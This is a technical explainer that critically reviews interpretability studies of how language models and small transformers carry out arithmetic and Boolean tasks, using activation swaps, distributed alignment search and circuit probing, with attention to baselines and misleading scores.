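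Lack of computing power is probably not what has prevented a rerun on other models. Each alignment on Alpaca took about an hour and a half on one A100 graphics processor. *Interpretability at Scale* estimates that Bloom-176B, a model 25 times larger, would need a rotation matrix with 205 million entries, about 12 times as many as Alpaca's, and considers this feasible if the model is spread over several processors. A current model would also make far fewer mistakes on the task than Alpaca, which gets 15% wrong, so a failed swap would be much easier to interpret.

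## In what order does GPT-2 add three numbers?

The equality and price tasks have yes-or-no answers, so a useless swap gives the predicted answer in about half of the trials or more. An addition task has many possible answers, so a useless swap rarely gives the predicted one by chance. A network could also add three numbers in different orders, starting with any of the three pairs, or compute the total directly.

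In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) looked for the order in which the 12-layer GPT-2 small adds three numbers. They fine-tuned it on prompts of the form "X+Y+Z=", where each number is between 1 and 10, until it made no mistakes. There are 1,000 such prompts, with answers from 3 to 30. The network picks its answer from a list of possible sums rather than writing out digits, so the format doesn't require carrying, as two-digit addition on paper does.

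### Seven candidates for the intermediate variable

Pîslar and colleagues wrote seven high-level models, each with a single intermediate variable. The variable is one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three, and the final step adds any remaining numbers. For each variable and each layer, they used DAS to look for a matching subspace in the combined activity at all six tokens, which has 4,608 dimensions. Subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions gave similar results.

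Suppose the base is 2+3+4 and the source is 5+1+6. The seven models predict these answers after a swap:

| Variable | Value on the base | Value on the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 5 | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| Z | 4 | 6 | 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 |
| X+Y | 5 | 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Y+Z | 7 | 7 | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| X+Z | 6 | 11 | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| X+Y+Z | 9 | 12 | 12 |

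This pair is a good test of X+Y, because 10 differs from the correct answers to both prompts (9 and 12). It is a poor test of Y+Z, which is 7 in both, so a swap that changed nothing would also pass. Such coincidences are uncommon. With bases and sources spread evenly over the 1,000 prompts, a swap with no effect would score 0.10 for a single number and 0.07 for a sum of two, and these scores would be reversed for a block that held only the final answer.

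Pîslar and colleagues compared rival variables by aligning each one separately, so the subspace they found for X+Y could overlap with the one for Z. Their experiment was therefore not a joint test like the 2021 addition example by Geiger and colleagues, in which X+Y and Z each needed its own location.

A single swap still tests part of the joint claim. Copying the X+Y block from the source into the base gives the same layer state as copying everything except that block from the base into the source. If X+Y matched perfectly, the rest of the layer would therefore have to work as Z. By the same argument, the rest would have to work as X if Y+Z matched perfectly, and as Y if X+Z did. The experiment does not include a trial that takes X+Y from one source and Z from another while the remainder of the layer keeps its values from the base.

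### What matched at each layer

Up to about layer 4, DAS found X, Y and Z separately with high accuracy. At layer 11, only the full sum still matched. Between these layers the scores changed gradually, with X+Y and Z scoring higher than the other single numbers and partial sums. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network starts with three separate numbers and ends with their total, with no sharp steps in between.

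The full-sum model matched perfectly at every layer, including the early ones where the network had apparently not added anything. This model predicts that the network will give the source's answer after a swap. A block that holds the total passes this test, but so does one that holds 5, 1 and 6 separately, because later layers can still add them. Copying the whole layer from the source would pass in any network that answers correctly. The answer-only score, as defined for the earlier tasks, is 1.00 for this model, so a perfect match is no evidence about intermediate steps.

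It does show that 256 dimensions are enough to carry everything that affects the answer. This isn't surprising, because before the first layer each number's token can have only ten activity patterns. These vary in at most nine directions, so 27 directions are enough to represent all three numbers.

A match for X+Y is ambiguous in the same way. A block that stored 5 and 1 separately would turn the base into 5+1+4, giving 10, as the X+Y model predicts. Before the first layer, all three partial sums would match for this reason. Evidence of adding requires a layer where X+Y still matches but X and Y no longer match by themselves. The middle layers show this pattern only partly, with X+Y scoring higher than both X and Y. The good score for Z is also consistent with the network adding X and Y first, because Z should stay separate longest if it is added last.

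So X+Y is the best candidate for the first step. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the cause is GPT-2's attention, which carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. At the token for Y, the network can combine X with Y, but Z hasn't appeared yet. However, their result comes from one fine-tuned network, and even X+Y matched only partially in the layers where the addition seems to happen.

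The result at layer 11 is more informative than the loss of the match in the last layer of the equality network. There, the arithmetic of a weighted sum guaranteed failure, whatever the network had stored. Here, a network could keep X+Y and Z apart until the very end, because a weighted sum can do the last addition. Let P stand for X+Y, and let the network give each possible answer k the score

$$2k(P+Z)-k^2=(2kP-k^2)+2kZ$$

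The score is highest when k equals P+Z, and it splits into one part that depends on P and another on Z. Swapping P would therefore work perfectly even in the last layer. GPT-2 evidently doesn't store the numbers this way, since it has merged them by layer 11.

A different kind of experiment suggests caution about where any partial sum is stored. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied A+B+C, with numbers from 0 to 100, in Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer language model that they didn't fine-tune. They replaced each token's activity after the first 15 layers with its average over many prompts that had the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere, so the activity at B's token no longer depended on A. They then let the last token collect information from the other tokens in only two layers, and kept the other tokens from exchanging any information.

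This stripped-down network still got 99.5% of the prompts right that the full network had answered correctly. Llama therefore doesn't need to add A and B at the token for B and bring in C later. It might still add A and B before C at the last token, which the experiment doesn't test. The full network might also compute A+B at the earlier token without using that sum to answer. In GPT-2, each swap covered all six tokens, so a match for X+Y could come from the token for Y, the end of the prompt, or several tokens together.

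### Giving different inputs to different models

Pîslar and colleagues attribute the partial matches in the middle layers to differences between prompts. They think the network may have added X and Y by layer 7 on one prompt but still be holding them separately at that layer on another.

They express this idea with a combined model, which divides the inputs into groups and uses a different high-level model for each. In their example, the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and computes the total directly when X is larger. They made up this rule to explain the definition and did not find it in GPT-2. Inputs that fit no other group go to the full-sum model, which they call trivial because it matches the network regardless of the steps between input and output.

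A combined model is scored on its strength, which is the share of inputs it assigns to non-trivial models, and its faithfulness, which is the IIA within the groups. A combined model that assigns every input to the full sum has perfect faithfulness but zero strength. If it assigns every input to X+Y instead, it has full strength, but its faithfulness is only the IIA of X+Y.

To form the groups, Pîslar and colleagues first test every pair of inputs under every non-trivial model, once in each direction. For 1,000 inputs, this takes 999,000 swaps per model. A pair gets a weight w of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does. For n inputs in total and a group of m inputs, the two scores are

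$$\text{strength}=1-\frac{n_{\text{trivial}}}{n},\qquad \text{faithfulness of a group}=\frac{2\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}}{m(m-1)}$$

The experimenters choose the lowest faithfulness they will accept, and a greedy procedure then builds the groups.

1. For each model, rank the inputs by how many other inputs they are linked to.
2. Add inputs in that order for as long as the group's faithfulness stays at or above the threshold.
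3. Keep the largest group that any model has produced, and assign its inputs to that model.
4. Remove those inputs and repeat with the rest, until no model can take any more.
5. Give whatever is left to the full-sum model.

In a small example from the paper, each of the three numbers is 1 or 2, so there are eight inputs, and the faithfulness threshold is 0.4. One model gets a group of five inputs with a faithfulness of 0.45. The other model has no successful swaps among the remaining three inputs, so those inputs are assigned to the trivial model. The strength is therefore five out of eight.

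At layer 7 of the addition network, Pîslar and colleagues tried thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At 0.9 and above, these combinations of models covered more inputs than their members did alone: X+Y with X or Y, Y+Z with Z, and X+Z with Z. Combining all the models covered the most. The advantage disappeared at 0.8.

Much of this advantage follows from the procedure itself. The first group is the largest that any single model can produce, and later groups can only add to it, so a combination always covers at least as many inputs as its best member. The size of the gain is more interesting, as is whether the groups correspond to anything in the network.

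The scoring also becomes more lenient as the number of groups grows, because faithfulness counts only swaps in which the base and the source belong to the same group. If a combined model splits the 1,000 inputs equally between an X group and an X+Y group, about half of all pairs have one prompt in each group, and failed swaps between those prompts don't lower the score.

A prompt can be in the X+Y group even if the network had not added X and Y on that prompt, because a block that holds the two numbers separately also passes the X+Y test. The greedy procedure assigns a prompt to whichever model has the larger group, without checking whether the other model also fits. Supporting the claim that the network had finished adding X and Y on some prompts would require showing that swapping X alone fails on them.

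The partial scores may also have causes other than differences between kinds of input. Swaps might succeed when the base and source numbers are close together and fail when they are far apart, so that failures depend on the pair of prompts rather than on either one alone. Or the network's answers might usually be off by one. IIA scores 11 and 25 as equally wrong when the correct answer is 10, so the average size of the error would help to separate a nearly correct account from a bad one.

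### A Boolean task where useless swaps cover most inputs

The second task is to work out the truth value of an expression such as "not (X and not Y)". X and Y are each true or false, the word joining them is "and" or "or", and a "not" may or may not appear before X, before Y and before the whole bracket. These six two-way choices give 64 possible inputs. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it answered all of them correctly.

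The network could solve the task from the inside out. It would first compute X′, which is X after any "not" in front of it, then do the same for Y, combine the two, and apply the outer "not" last. Alternatively, it could use De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside, which turns "not (X and not Y)" into "(not X) or Y". In that case, it would compute V, which is X after both its own "not" and the outer one. Pîslar and colleagues wrote one high-level model for each input and each intermediate value in the two methods.

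They analysed layer 10, where these models' scores begin to differ. At perfect faithfulness, no single model covered more than half of the inputs. Combining X′ with either X or the "not" in front of X raised coverage to 75%, and combining V with that same "not" raised it to 88%. At a threshold of 0.8, every model covered all 64 inputs by itself.

These figures need a baseline, which the paper doesn't give. Suppose the subspace for X′ has no effect on the network. X′ is true in 32 of the inputs, and swapping its value between any two of them replaces "true" with "true". The high-level model therefore predicts no change, which is always correct because the subspace has no effect. So even a useless subspace covers 50% of the inputs with perfect faithfulness.

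The same trick works on the remaining 32 inputs. Half of them have a "not" in front of X. Swapping the "not" between any two of those 16 inputs should also change nothing, so a useless subspace for that variable covers them perfectly. Together, the two useless subspaces cover 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%.

| | Three-number addition | Boolean logic |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 1,000 | 64 |
| Covered by one model with a useless subspace | 10% | 50% |
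| Covered by two models with useless subspaces | up to 19% | 75% |
| Reported for one model at layer 10 | – | 50% or less |
| Reported for two models at layer 10 | – | 75% or 88% |

So one could get the rise from 50% to 75% without finding either variable. The 88% is eight inputs better, but a different pair of uninformative subspaces could beat it. In 32 of the inputs, the other half of the bracket already settles the answer, as in "X′ and false", so a subspace with no effect is always right about the "not" in front of X. In the other 32 inputs, the answer is V, so a subspace that carried only the final answer would always be right about V. Together, these two subspaces would cover all 64 inputs.

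The real subspaces were probably not useless. Full coverage at a threshold of 0.8 means that the trained alignments scored at least 0.8, whereas a useless swap for X, X′, V or the "not" in front of X would score 0.75 over the whole task. But this margin is small, and it comes from the total IIA. The coverage figures, which are the evidence offered for combining models, don't distinguish the real subspaces from useless ones.

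The addition task is much less prone to this problem. At most a tenth of the inputs share any one value of X or of X+Y, so a large group with perfect faithfulness would mean that many swaps had changed the answer as predicted.

In *PLOT*, Chang and colleagues avoid the problem by using two test sets for each variable, one in which the source changes the variable's value and one in which it doesn't. They point out that a method that has found nothing can score perfectly on the second set. Applying this approach to combined models would mean scoring a group only on pairs in which the variable differs. The 32 inputs in which X′ is true contain no such pairs, so that group would drop out.

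Groups of this kind occur in practice. Li and colleagues applied a similar sorting method to Llama-3.1-8B, using a subspace trained to hold the language that people speak in a given city. Its IIA on new examples was only 14.3%. Sorting the cities produced an English-speaking group and a Spanish-speaking group, each with an internal IIA of about 98%. Swapping the language between two cities in the same group shouldn't change anything, so the high IIA is weak evidence that the subspace holds the language. Li and colleagues interpret the groups as a sign that the subspace fails to represent language in general.

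### Do the groups explain the network?

Pîslar and colleagues choose the groups based on which swaps succeeded, then report faithfulness on those same swaps, and they don't describe any held-out inputs. For the Boolean task, they trained the alignments on 4,096 pairs, which is also the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs can form. A layer holds 11,520 numbers for the Boolean prompt, and choosing 256 directions among them leaves about 2.9 million free parameters, so the search had ample capacity to memorise. It evidently didn't memorise everything, because no single model covered more than half of the inputs at perfect faithfulness.

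Training for the addition task used 256,000 pairs out of a million, so at least 74% of the swaps used for grouping were new combinations. Simple memorisation of pairs is therefore unlikely to explain the addition scores. However, each input appeared in about 500 training pairs, so the groups might not hold for inputs that weren't in training.

The groups are also just lists of inputs. Pîslar and colleagues report how many inputs the groups cover, but not what the inputs in a group have in common. A list can accurately record where X+Y matched, but it gives no prediction for a prompt that isn't on it, such as 11+3+4. The plain X+Y model does give one, though it is wrong about some other prompts.

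Geiger and colleagues discuss this trade-off in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They argue that a good explanation should help predict what a system will do in new circumstances, and they worry that a variable found by training may exist only on the inputs used to find it. They suggest that a simple algorithm with some errors can explain more than a complicated one adjusted to fit every case. By that standard, a combined model is worth its extra complexity only if a short rule determines which of its component models applies to each input, and the rule works on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

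Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to this. After sorting the inputs, they train a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. In one task, the language model Gemma-2-2B is given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who filled the cup. The high-level model stores the position of the relevant statement in the list. Across all inputs, only 24% of pairs passed the swap test in both directions. A simple rule picks out the good cases, in which the relevant statement is one of the first three or the last. Among the inputs it selects, 81% of pairs passed in both directions, and the IIA was 90%.

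A second classifier did better, with 97% of pairs and an IIA of 98%. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, which represents a layer's activity as a long list of features, most of them zero on any given input. Its rule is harder to put into words because it depends on the network's internal activity rather than the prompt. But both classifiers, unlike a list of inputs, make predictions about new inputs that could have been wrong.

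Sorting can also help improve the high-level model. In their GPT-2 experiment on "(A and B) or C", Li and colleagues took the split between the groups as a hint that the high-level model lacked a variable. They added "A and B" and ran DAS again, and the new variable aligned almost perfectly at a later token. Sorting the inputs for "A and B" at an earlier site then pointed to A as another variable.

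The same could work for three-number addition. If the prompts on which X+Y matches at layer 7 share a property, such as a small value of Z, an experimenter could write that property into the high-level model as a rule. They could then fine-tune GPT-2 on a wider range of numbers, fit the alignment and the rule on some of these numbers, and test both on the rest.

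## Can the tests tell apart two ways of computing the same arithmetic function?

In three-number addition, the rival models were hard to tell apart because the partial sums matched only partly in the middle layers. The comparison is cleaner when one function has two formulas with different intermediate steps. For example, a² − b² equals (a + b) × (a − b), so a network that always answers correctly could either square both numbers and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference.

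Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a small transformer on this function to find out which method it uses. The arithmetic is modulo 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7, the remainder after dividing 120 by 113. Both inputs run from 0 to 112, which makes 12,769 possible pairs. The network trained on 60% of them and got all the others right.

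The network has a single layer, in which an attention block brings information about a and b to the last token and an MLP (a small network applied to each token separately) then processes it. Each number is a single token with its own learned list of 128 values.

### One swap, four predictions

If the base is a = 5 and b = 3, and the source is a = 7 and b = 2, both formulas give 16 for the base and 45 for the source, but they predict different results for most swaps. The scores in the table come from Boundless DAS, which learns the width of each block along with the rotation.

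| Variable replaced | Predicted answer | IIA after attention | IIA after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 49 − 9 = 40 | 98% | 2% |
| −b² | 25 − 4 = 21 | 99% | 2% |
| a + b | 9 × 2 = 18 | 1% | 2% |
| a − b | 8 × 5 = 40 | 1% | 2% |

After attention, the two squares match almost perfectly, while the sum and the difference don't match at all. (The two predictions of 40 are a coincidence. With random inputs, the a² and a − b models agree in only about one trial in 113.)

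Lepori and colleagues describe replacing one value at a time and give one score per variable, so they seem to have aligned the variables separately. Separate alignment matters less here than for the price limits, because the argument about X+Y and Z in GPT-2 also applies. If a block scores 98% for a², the rest of the layer scores about 98% for −b². Double swaps of two smaller blocks remain untested.

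Memorisation probably doesn't explain the high scores either. A rotation of 128 dimensions has 8,128 independent angles, and the search fitted it to only 2,500 trials. But the searches for a + b and a − b could adjust just as many angles and still ended at 1%.

### Why 113 possible answers help

A swap that has no effect agrees with the a² model only when a has the same square in the base and the source. Every nonzero square modulo 113 comes from exactly two numbers. For example, 5 and 108 both have the square 25, because 108 is 113 − 5. If all inputs are equally likely, the squares agree in 225 of 12,769 cases, so the change-nothing score is 1.8%. The change-nothing score for the other three variables and the answer-only score are also 1.8%. Both scores were 50% in hierarchical equality and about 65% in the notebook version of the price task.

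Having many possible answers also makes nearly every trial informative. In more than 96% of trials, the a² model predicts an answer that differs from both the base's and the source's, compared with 12.5% in the price notebook. A score of 98% therefore means that few of the informative trials failed.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a perfect score for one algorithm need not exclude another. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on exclusive or, a yes-or-no task where the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tested two rival algorithms for it by trying every group of units. Both algorithms had alignments with an IIA of 100%, 159 in total. When they trained networks on several logic functions at once, fewer explanations remained, but the decline levelled off after four functions. Their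 search differs from DAS, so the counts don't carry over to the arithmetic network.

### Does the layer hold a² or just a?

The ambiguity that affected X+Y in GPT-2 remains even with more possible answers. Replacing *a* always gives the same answer as replacing *a*², so a block that held *a* would pass the test for *a*².

The network could still use the product formula if attention only copies a and b to the last token and the MLP then computes their sum and difference and multiplies them. In that case, the swaps after attention would probably give the same four scores, because a and b would each have a block but the network would not have computed their sum yet. The DAS results are therefore evidence against a network that already holds a + b and a − b after attention, but they don't rule out one that computes them in the MLP.

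Circuit probing, the method that Lepori and colleagues introduced, can separate a from a². It looks for a part of the network's weights that computes a proposed variable:

1. Freeze the network and choose one block, such as attention.
2. Learn which of the block's neurons to keep, so that inputs with the same value of the variable produce similar outputs and inputs with different values produce different ones. A penalty favours keeping few neurons.
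3. Pick one output at random for each value of the variable, as a reference.
4. Classify new inputs by the reference closest to their output.
5. Remove the selected neurons from the full network and see whether it can still do the task.

The best evidence that the network uses squares comes from the classifier's accuracy. If the selected neurons passed on a but not its square, the reference for 25 would come from either 5 or 108, and the classifier would recognise only that one, so it would be right about half the time. It was right 99% of the time for both squares, and 1% of the time for a + b and for a − b. The neurons' outputs for 5 and 108 must therefore be nearly the same, so the rest of the network could not use them to compute a + b, because it could not distinguish 5 + 3 from 108 + 3.

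Another network in the same paper computes a² + b modulo 113, so it does not need b². Ordinary probes, both linear and non-linear, still read b² from its activity with 100% accuracy, because b determines b². Circuit probing scored 54.9% on b², close to the 50% expected from b alone. In the a² − b² network, ordinary probes also read both squares perfectly but failed on the sum and the difference. Their success with the squares is weak evidence that the network computes them, since the probes would also have succeeded if the layer held only a and b.

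The circuits for the two squares each contain about 53% of the attention block's parameters, so the other parameters might still pass on whether a was 5 or 108. Training a probe on the block's full output to distinguish such pairs would test this directly.

### Ablation, erasure and retraining

Removing either square's circuit cut the network's accuracy from 100% to below 1%. This is weaker support than it seems, because removing half of a block could ruin almost any network. As a control in their study of language models, Lepori and colleagues also removed random sets of the same number of neurons, but they report no such control here. In the a² + b network, removing the supposed circuit for b² also destroyed performance, even though that circuit did not compute b². For a + b and a − b, the search kept no neurons, so there was nothing to remove.

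They also tried erasing from the layer everything that a linear probe could use to read a variable. Accuracy fell to 1.8% when they erased either square and to about 35% when they erased a + b or a − b. The larger drop favours the squares, but it is odd that erasing the sum did so much damage when a linear probe couldn't read the sum before the erasure. They count this as weak support.

Retraining gave more independent evidence. The network learned to compute a² faster than a new network did, but learned a + b more slowly. This would be expected if it had merged 5 with 108, because addition requires telling them apart and squaring does not.

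Different methods don't always agree in this way. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained a transformer to pick out one digit of a number in a given base. For example, the tens digit of 47 in base 10 is 4. Linear probes could read the intermediate values of the standard formula. But when Darade and Thorat traced how the requested digit position affected the output, the route they found did not carry those values.

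### Why the match disappears after the MLP

After the MLP, the scores for the squares fall to 2%, about what a swap with no effect would get. The MLP has probably combined the squares into the final answer. Erasing −b² at this point left accuracy at 99.9%, which supports that explanation.

A network with perfect accuracy must combine a² and −b² in the MLP, because only a weighted sum follows it, apart from some rescaling. A weighted sum can do the last step of ordinary addition, as the scoring rule for GPT-2 showed, but that rule fails when totals wrap around. If a = 8 and b = 22, then a² is 64 and −b² is 81 modulo 113. They add up to 145, which wraps around to 32. The rule would instead give the highest score to 112, the largest available answer and so the closest to 145. It fails in this way for about half of all pairs.

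### Was the product a realistic alternative?

There was reason to expect squares before anyone ran the tests. *Grokking Modular Polynomials (2024)* proposes that networks can learn a modular function of two numbers, in a way that extends to new pairs, if it has the form

$$h\big(g_1(a)+g_2(b)\big)$$

where each g depends on one number only. The function a² − b² fits this form directly, with a² and −b² as the two terms. In that paper's experiments, networks with two layers of weights reached 100% on new pairs for (4a + b²)³ modulo 97. Adding the term ab, which breaks the form, reduced this to 2.27%. The extension to transformers is a conjecture.

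Squares also take little computation in this network, because it learns a separate list of values for each number. The list for 5 can store the information the network needs about 25, with no multiplication. The product formula, however, requires the network to combine a and b twice and then multiply the results, all within one layer.

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, provide weak evidence in the same direction. They trained one-layer transformers on a² − b² modulo 97, reusing frozen parts from networks that had learned a + b or a − b. If these networks naturally computed a² − b² as (a + b)(a − b), such parts might have helped. Instead, the networks needed 40 to 70% of all pairs for training, compared with 30% when they started from scratch. But parts from a network that had learned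 a × b didn't help either, so frozen parts may hinder training on this task regardless of what they compute.

The experiment therefore tests the methods on a network where one answer was likely from the start. A stronger test would include a network known to multiply the sum by the difference, perhaps with hand-set weights, to see whether the scores reverse. The result also may not hold for language models. A one-layer network trained on one function has little capacity to represent additional quantities, whereas a large model could compute both squares and sums and use them for different purposes.

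### A variable that two tasks share

Lepori and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on two tasks at once. Each input contains a task label and three numbers, a, b and c. Both tasks share one variable, the remainder of a after division by 29. The first task also uses the remainder of b after division by 31, and the second uses the remainder of c after division by 23.

| Task | Variable | IIA after attention | IIA after the MLP |
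|---|---|---|---|
| First | Remainder of a (shared) | 93% | 3% |
| First | Remainder of b | 93% | 3% |
| Second | Remainder of a (shared) | 93% | 4% |
| Second | Remainder of c | 94% | 4% |

The results follow the same pattern as for the squares. A random source has the same remainder as the base in roughly 3 to 4% of trials, so the scores after the MLP are about what a swap with no effect would get. The scores at the inputs are ambiguous, because replacing a with the source's a predicts the same answer as replacing only a's remainder.

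These scores don't show whether the network computes the shared remainder once for both tasks or has a separate mechanism for each. To find out, Lepori and colleagues removed the circuits they had found with circuit probing.

| Circuit removed | Accuracy on the first task | Accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, found on the first task | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Shared, found on the second task | 3.6% | 3.6% |
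| Remainder of b | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Remainder of c | 48% | 4.8% |

Removing the circuit for the shared variable, a, ruined performance on both tasks, whichever task had been used to find it. Removing the circuit for b or c ruined performance on the task that needs it and reduced accuracy on the other to 28% or 48%. This suggests that both tasks reuse one mechanism for a, and that the mechanisms for b and c are only partly separate. The experimenters removed neurons only from the weights that feed into attention, because the circuits for b and c were mostly distinct there but overlapped almost completely in the attention block's output weights.

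Swapping activity between tasks could test the reuse more directly. An experimenter could use the first task to learn which block holds the remainder of *a*, then replace that block's activity with its activity on an input labelled as the second task. If the network uses one mechanism for both tasks and stores the result in the same form, the first task's answer should change as the high-level model predicts.

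## Do language models compute a separate carry when they add two-digit numbers?

To add 17 and 25 on paper, you add the units to get 12, write down the 2, and carry the 1 into the tens, where 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. As a high-level model, this method takes two numbers with tens digits a₁₀ and b₁₀ and units digits a₁ and b₁. It has three intermediate variables, the units sum u, the carry c and the tens sum t:

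$$u=a_1+b_1,\qquad c=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }u\ge 10\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad t=a_{10}+b_{10}+c$$

The answer is 10t plus the last digit of u. The units digits affect the tens only through c, so changing c alone should change the tens sum t by 1 and the answer by 10.

*MIB* uses a slightly shorter version, which computes the carry and the last digit of the answer directly from the units digits. It tests for only the carry, so it isn't a joint test of the variables.

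### Searching for the carry in Llama and Gemma

The prompts are questions such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?", in six wordings. Llama-3.1-8B answers 96% of them correctly and Gemma-2 2B answers 65%. The experimenters searched every layer at two tokens, the end of the second number and the end of the prompt, and kept the better token for each layer. They either swapped the token's whole activity or used DAS to find 16 directions to swap. They also used three methods that select from ready-made directions: single units, principal components (the directions in which the activity varies most) and sparse-autoencoder features.

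Half of the test pairs were random. In the other half, which we call carry-only pairs, the source kept the tens digits of both numbers but changed whether the units carry, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71.

| What the swap replaces | Llama, average over layers | Llama, best layer | Gemma, average over layers | Gemma, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activity | 35% | 45% | 29% | 35% |
| Selected units | 47% | 58% | 33% | 43% |
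| Selected principal components | 37% | 56% | 32% | 44% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 38% | 55% | 32% | 44% |
| Directions found by DAS | 54% | 65% | 31% | 35% |

*MIB* describes the Gemma results as no better than chance and the Llama results as showing only faint signs of success. It suggests that the results differ because Llama treats a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma uses a separate token for each digit.

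A better search might have found more, but the one improvement researchers have tried on the carry made no difference. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition built on the benchmark, in which one entry added a non-linear step to the training of DAS. This raised Llama's best score for the country a city belongs to from 64% to 79%, but left its best score for the carry at 65%.

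### An apparent carry that may be the answer

On the carry-only pairs, the swaps at first seemed to find a carry in Llama, at the last token in the middle layers. But the experimenters noticed that in these pairs the carry was perfectly correlated with the tens digit of the answer. Take 17 + 25 = 42 as the base, which has a carry, and compare two sources that have none:

| Source | Source's answer | Result of swapping the carry | Result of swapping the answer's tens digit |
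|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 21 | 33 | 32 | 32 |
| 41 + 32 | 73 | 32 | 72 |

The source 12 + 21 has the same tens digits as the base, 1 and 2, so its finished tens digit can differ from the base's only because of the carry. Bringing over that digit, 3, therefore has the same effect as removing the carry. When the source is 41 + 32, whose tens digits differ from the base's, removing the carry still gives 32, but bringing over the finished tens digit, 7, gives 72.

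Most random pairs are like the second source, and the experimenters report total failure on these. They conclude that the site in the middle layers probably holds the answer's tens digit.

The overall scores fit this conclusion. If all digits are equally likely, the base and source have the same carry in about half of random pairs. A swap with no effect is right on those pairs and wrong on all carry-only pairs, so it scores about 25% overall. A site that held only the answer's tens digit would be right on every carry-only pair and about a tenth of random pairs, scoring about 55%. The best DAS score in Llama, 65%, is not far above that. If DAS got every carry-only pair right, it got only 30% of random pairs right, fewer than a swap with no effect would.

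In the benchmark's example of a carry-only pair, swapping the entire answer would pass the test. The base is 17 + 75 = 92 and the source is 11 + 71 = 82. Both answers end in 2, so the source's answer is the same as what the high-level model predicts when the carry changes. If all carry-only pairs were like this, a site that held only the final answer would score about 50%. That may be why swapping Llama's whole activity, which can't isolate any variable, reached 45%.

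A cleaner test would use random pairs in which the carry differs. A swap that had no effect would then score 0%, and swapping the answer's tens digit would score about 10%, so even a modest success rate would be informative.

The failure does not rule out a carry somewhere in Llama. The network could store the carry at a token between the two that the experimenters searched. It could also compute the carry more than once, since attention can return to the two numbers at any later layer. Replacing one copy would then have little effect.

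### How Llama works out six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how the same Llama model answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They also tested weekdays, 24-hour times and plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. Language models are known to represent months and weekdays in a circle, so Llama might answer the August question by moving six places around a circle of twelve months.

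Their simplest high-level model has a starting value (August), an offset (six) and an answer (February). A fuller one turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, takes the remainder after dividing by 12, and turns the resulting 2 into February. Neither model splits a number into digits, so neither has a carry.

They used DAS to find the three variables of the simple model at the last token, with up to 16 directions for each variable. In layer 18 of 32, the scores on new pairs were:

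| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The two middle columns are more informative than the last, which, like the full-sum scores for GPT-2, gives no evidence about intermediate steps. A swap with no effect would score about 8% for months and 1% for plain addition. The score for the starting month drops by about 80 points right after the MLP in layer 18, so Llama seems to combine the month with the offset in this MLP. In plain addition, Llama may already have partly combined the two numbers by then, which would explain the lower scores.

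To test whether Llama computes the number 14 on the way to February, Feucht and colleagues copied activity from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, using the subspaces DAS had found for the answers to the two tasks. The model tended to output 14, rather than the 2 or some sign of February that would be expected if it had already moved around a circle of months. Such swaps gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, even though the answer to both is March. In the other direction, activity from 6 + 8 made Llama answer a month question with "February".

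This is much better evidence for an intermediate variable than any of the carry scores, because the prediction, 14, differs from both the base's answer and the source's. The swap also revealed the correct sum (30 for "twenty months after October", for example) in 63% of the month questions that Llama got wrong. Llama evidently often finds the sum but then fails to convert it into a month.

The results support a procedure with two steps, adding and then wrapping around to a month. They don't support the school algorithm over any other way of adding, since Feucht and colleagues did not test for digits or a carry. They do give another reason to think the benchmark's apparent carry is part of the answer, because in the same model both the sum and the apparent carry appear at the last token, the sum around layer 18 and the apparent carry in the middle layers.

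### Adding on several circles at once

Feucht and colleagues use "base-10 addition" to mean that Llama represents sums on circles whose periods suit the decimal system. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, so numbers that differ by T share a position. On the circle with period 10, the angle gives the last digit. Linear probes trained on plain addition could recover the sum's position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

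To add two numbers on a circle, you add their angles. For 17 + 25, two of the circles give:

| Period | Angle of 17 | Angle of 25 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, the same place as 72° | The last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 61.2° | 90° | 151.2° | The sum is 42 |

The period-100 circle would be enough by itself if the network could read it exactly. With a less exact reading, the network can also use the other circle, which gives the last digit, 2. The candidates are then 32, 42, 52 and so on, which are 36° apart on the period-100 circle, so any reading less than 18° off picks out 42.

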